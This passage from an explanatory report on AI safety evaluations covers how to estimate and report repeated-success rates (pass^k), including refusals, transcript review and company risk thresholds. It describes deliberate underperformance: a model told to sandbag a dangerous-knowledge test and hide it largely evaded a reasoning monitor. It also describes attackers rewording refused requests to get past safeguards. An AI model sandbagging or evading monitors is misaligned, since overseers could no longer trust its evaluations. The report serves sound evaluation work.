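A refusal also sets an attacker back less than a failed break-in does. It usually comes before the model has touched the target, so the attacker can reword the request and try again without alerting the defenders. Counting a refusal as the failure that ends a series pathway therefore understates the threat, unless the AI company closes the account in response.

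The best way to distinguish refusals from inability is to test a version of the model without safeguards. AISI did this in hacking tests in the summer of 2026 to measure the models' maximum capabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator should report the refusal rate separately from the success rate on the trials the model attempted. That success rate may be biased if the model refuses harder tasks more often.

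A model may also fail on purpose, so a low score can't rule out a capability unless the evaluator has good evidence that the model was trying.

### Reading the transcripts

Unlike a grade of "fail", the transcript often shows whether the model can't do the task, ran out of time or was stopped by something else.

- **Could not do it:** The model had working tools and plenty of budget left, but misunderstood the problem, repeated a method that didn't work or submitted a wrong answer.
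- **Did not have time:** The model was still making discoveries or completing steps when it reached the limit.
- **Was stopped:** The transcript ends in a refusal, a block by the AI company's filters or a fault in the test.

Some transcripts are ambiguous. A run that reaches the limit may have been repeating the same steps for hours, and more time might not have helped. In AISI's study, one model gave up with a long message saying that it didn't have the program files it needed. That message could be an excuse or an accurate report of a broken task, so the evaluator has to check whether the files were there.

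Suppose a model succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. The evaluator reads the six failures and finds that two ran out of tokens, two were refusals, one was a server crash and one was a real mistake.

| Treatment of the five doubtful trials | Successes | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 14 of 20 | 2.4% |
| Exclude | 14 of 15 | 47% |
| Assume they would have succeeded | 19 of 20 | 60% |

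The evaluator should rerun the five doubtful trials with more tokens, no safeguards and a working server. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report the range from 2.4% to 60%. Statistical uncertainty widens that range further.

To find wrongly failed trials, the evaluator needs to read only the failures, and a model with a high pass^k has few of them. Finding wrongly passed trials means reading successes too. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that people who read about 75 transcripts and find no flaws can rule out a flaw rate above 5%, assuming they notice 80% of flaws. An AI scanner that notices half of them would need about 120 transcripts.

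A 5% limit is too loose for pass^k, because a test that wrongly failed 5% of successful trials would cap pass^8 at 66%. The same human readers would need to read about 370 transcripts to rule out a rate above 1%.

AI judges can help with the reading, but people should check their conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues used two AI judges, which flagged 35 and 33 of the 50 airline tasks, while the researchers confirmed 25. In Ye and colleagues' tests, an AI judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations that simple automated rules had caught, even though it had the full conversation and the grading code. Evaluators should use a rule when one can settle the question, such as whether the run hit its token limit.

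The transcripts can also contain errors. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 archived airline records listed the grader's actions as if they were the agent's. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct solution. Someone reading only those records might have concluded that the agent had solved the task and the grader had wrongly failed it.

### When a low pass^k is a lower bound

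If some failures came from causes that an attacker could remove, such as a small budget, poor tools or refusals, and the evaluator hasn't rerun those trials, a low pass^k is a lower bound on what the model can do. The report should state how many failures each cause explains. It should also give the lower end of the confidence interval, because a lucky set of trials can produce an estimate above the true pass^k even in a restricted test.

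The recorded successes also have to be real, because if the grader wrongly passes some trials and wrongly fails others, the errors push pass^k in opposite directions. The measured value is then neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

Before reporting a low pass^k as an ordinary estimate of the model's reliability, an evaluator should read every failure and confirm that the model had working tools, attempted the task and still got it wrong. The evaluator should also check that a larger token budget no longer improves the results. Even then, the estimate applies only to the harness and prompts used in the test.

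## Turning the measurement into a statement about risk

A measured success rate affects a safety decision when someone compares it with a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have published thresholds that describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Their definitions use words such as "reliable" and "end-to-end" without giving a number of trials or a success rate, so evaluators have to decide how often a model must succeed to meet them.

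### "Reliably", "consistently" and "end-to-end" in published thresholds

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the company's highest cyber level, if it either develops working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack end-to-end against hardened targets. "Many" refers to the number of systems, and "end-to-end" to how much of the attack the model does itself. Neither term specifies how often the model must succeed, so a model that met the second condition once in fifty attempts would seem to qualify, as would one that never failed.

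A lot depends on this judgement. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas. In 29 hours, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model also broke the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI gives the time each success took, but not the number of attempts.

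The missing number matters less than it might seem for this kind of work, because an attacker can look for flaws in their own copy of a browser, where a failed attempt uses only computing time, and can use one working exploit many times. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in one trial out of ten, and the exploit then works on 95% of the machines it is used against. The model's pass^10 at producing exploits is one in ten billion, but the exploit has about a 60% chance of working on ten machines in a row. One of Meta's thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum listed it in early 2026, includes the phrase "reliable exploitation" of critical unknown flaws, which could mean either that the model reliably produces exploits or that the exploits reliably work.

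Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk because of its ability to "consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets". But on Irregular's tests with real systems, the model solved only 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones. "Consistently" therefore probably refers to the variety of systems the model broke into, so the word is of little use for judging the risk from a plan that needs the same attack to work five times.

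For the most dangerous biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safeguards strong enough that even well-resourced groups would be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models", meaning trick them into giving forbidden help. "Reliably" here refers to how consistently the attackers succeed. A jailbreak that works one time in ten is unreliable, but it is good enough for someone who needs one answer and can keep asking.

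The number in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a limit on cost. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A dramatic speed-up in AI progress would also meet it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold, with "approximately comparable" costs.

A cost limit implies a minimum success rate when failures are easy to spot. If one attempt costs as much as paying a person to do the work, a 20% success rate is enough to stay within Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost. If an attempt costs a tenth as much, 2% is enough. So a model could be quite unreliable and still meet the threshold if its work is cheap to check.

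Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components of the research are becoming automated. As in OpenAI's definition, "end-to-end" describes how much of the work the AI does, and a model could do all of it on one attempt and fail on the next.

Leaving success rates out of the thresholds makes sense because the right value of k varies between threats, and a rate that is alarming for one may be harmless for another. But then the finding about a particular model has to include the numbers, or readers can't tell how much of it is judgement. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of its AI research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would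 like".

OpenAI already tests its safeguards for repeated success. In one test, which is pass^k from the defender's side, an automated attacker gets n attempts to extract harmful help, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. A safeguard that holds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of holding through 100 independent attempts.

### An assessment with 18 successes in 20 trials

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into company networks unnoticed. An evaluator builds a copy of a typical network and resets it before each trial. The model succeeds if it copies a protected file without raising an alarm, and it does so in 18 of 20 trials.

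| What the threat needs | Estimated chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | over 99.99% | 99.8% to 100% |
| One success, with no second chance | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Five successes in a row | 55% (unbiased) or 59% (plug-in) | 17% to 87% |

The intervals come from the Wilson interval for the success rate. A group that needs to break into only one of five similar companies is almost certain to succeed, and more trials would hardly change that conclusion. A group with one target and one attempt will probably succeed. If the group has to break into all five companies, and one failure would alert the rest, the test doesn't show whether the plan is likely or unlikely to work.

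Suppose the developer agreed before the test to add safeguards unless the results ruled out a pass^5 above 50%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on pass^5 is 91%, so the developer has to add them. Fourteen or fewer successes in the 20 trials would have ruled out a pass^5 above 50%, but even 20 successes would not have confirmed one, because the lower bound would be only 47%.

If the model can see when it has failed, the failure alerts nobody, and the group can try each company once more, the chance of getting into any given company rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of getting into all five rises from 59% to 95%. The interval for that second figure moves from 17–87% to 62–99.6%. Because the new interval is entirely above 50%, the same 20 trials are now enough to conclude that the plan is more likely than not to work, which they weren't without the retry.

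The 95% figure is correct only if a second try works as often as the first. If the second try works only half the time, the chance of getting into all five companies is 77%.

The evaluator can check whether retries are realistic by reading the two failed trials. Suppose that in one the model set off an alarm, and in the other it got stuck without anyone noticing. If only the second kind of failure allows a retry, the chance of getting into each company is 94.5%, and the chance of getting into all five is 75%. These figures are rough because they rest on one failure of each kind, but they are more realistic than assuming that every failure rules out a retry or that none does.

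Each of these figures is the chance that the plan works if a group tries it and the safeguards don't stop the group. Estimating risk also requires the number of groups that would try each year and the share that the safeguards would stop, which a test of the model can't measure. Suppose four groups a year would try and the safeguards would stop three. A Bayesian average with a uniform prior gives the remaining group a 51% chance of success if any failure ends the plan and 89% if each company allows a retry. That is about one completed plan every two years in the first case and nearly one a year in the second. If the safeguards stopped only two of the four groups, both rates would double.

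### Whether low reliability is a reason for less concern

Suppose the model had succeeded in only 10 of the 20 trials. A plan that needed five successes in a row would then have about a 3% chance of working by the plug-in estimate. It seems reasonable for the developer to worry less about that plan, and developers have made similar arguments.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might cause harm by acting against its developer's wishes. It found the evidence strongly reassuring about pathways that would require "extended, high-reliability execution and evasion of detection", and less reassuring about others. This is a sensible use of evidence of unreliability because it limits the conclusion to threats that a failure would stop.

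OpenAI makes a similar argument about its safeguards against biological weapons. It is less concerned about one harmful answer getting through, because it expects an attacker would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". Suppose someone needs ten forbidden answers, and each request has a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the first blocked request ends the attempt, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 6 in a million. If the person can keep rewording requests and opening new accounts, they need about 33 requests on average. The argument therefore depends on how well OpenAI's blocks and bans stop people from trying again.

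A developer that ignores reliability and treats one success as proof that a model can carry out a plan with no room for failure may add safeguards that get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including for people defending networks.

The main objection is that low reliability may not last. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular judged that the model was still unreliable at completing many kinds of cyberattack from start to finish by itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. When Irregular compared them on the same long attack scenarios, the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If all the scenarios were equally hard, the chance of five successes in a row would have risen about fiftyfold,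 from 0.14% to 7%.

Pass^k gives little warning of such a change. A developer that waited for pass^5 to reach 10% before preparing safeguards would not start until the success rate reached 63%. It would do better to base that decision on the average success rate.

Google's framework has alarms of this sort, called "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

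Attackers can also make up for an unreliable model by rehearsing on a copy of the target and using only the methods that work, retrying when a failure has few consequences, or having a person watch for mistakes. If a supervisor caught and corrected four out of five failures by the model that succeeds half the time, its success rate would rise to 90%. The chance of five successes in a row would rise from 3% to 59%, the same as for the model that succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. A test of the model working alone would not measure this improvement.

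A model might also fail on purpose. Deliberately failing even one trial in ten would cut an otherwise perfect pass^5 to 59%. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to.

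Low reliability is therefore a good reason to worry less about a particular threat from a particular model for a limited time. The developer needs evidence that failures would end the attack and that a human helper wouldn't change the result much. It should also decide in advance when the conclusion will stop applying. Anthropic did this in its 2025 report by stating the conditions under which the analysis would cover later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

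### What a report should state

Readers can check a conclusion about repeated success, or redo it under different assumptions, if the report gives at least the information below. The right-hand column shows this information for the invented test with 18 successes.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Trials (n) and successes (c) for each task | 20 trials and 18 successes on one task |
| k, and the reason for it | 5, because the plan requires access to all five companies |
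| Budget per trial | 50 million tokens; neither failed trial reached the limit |
| Excluded runs | One, after a power cut; counting it as a failure would lower the unbiased estimate of pass^5 from 55% to 42% |
| Safeguards | Switched off for every trial; no refusals |
| Failures that end the pathway | Any alarm; the model can retry after getting stuck unnoticed |

If the safeguards were on, the report should also show how much refusals affected the result. OpenAI did this for a set of questions about the practical steps of making a biological weapon. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% when refusals were counted as wrong and 90% when they were counted as correct. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model reached it depended on how refusals were scored.
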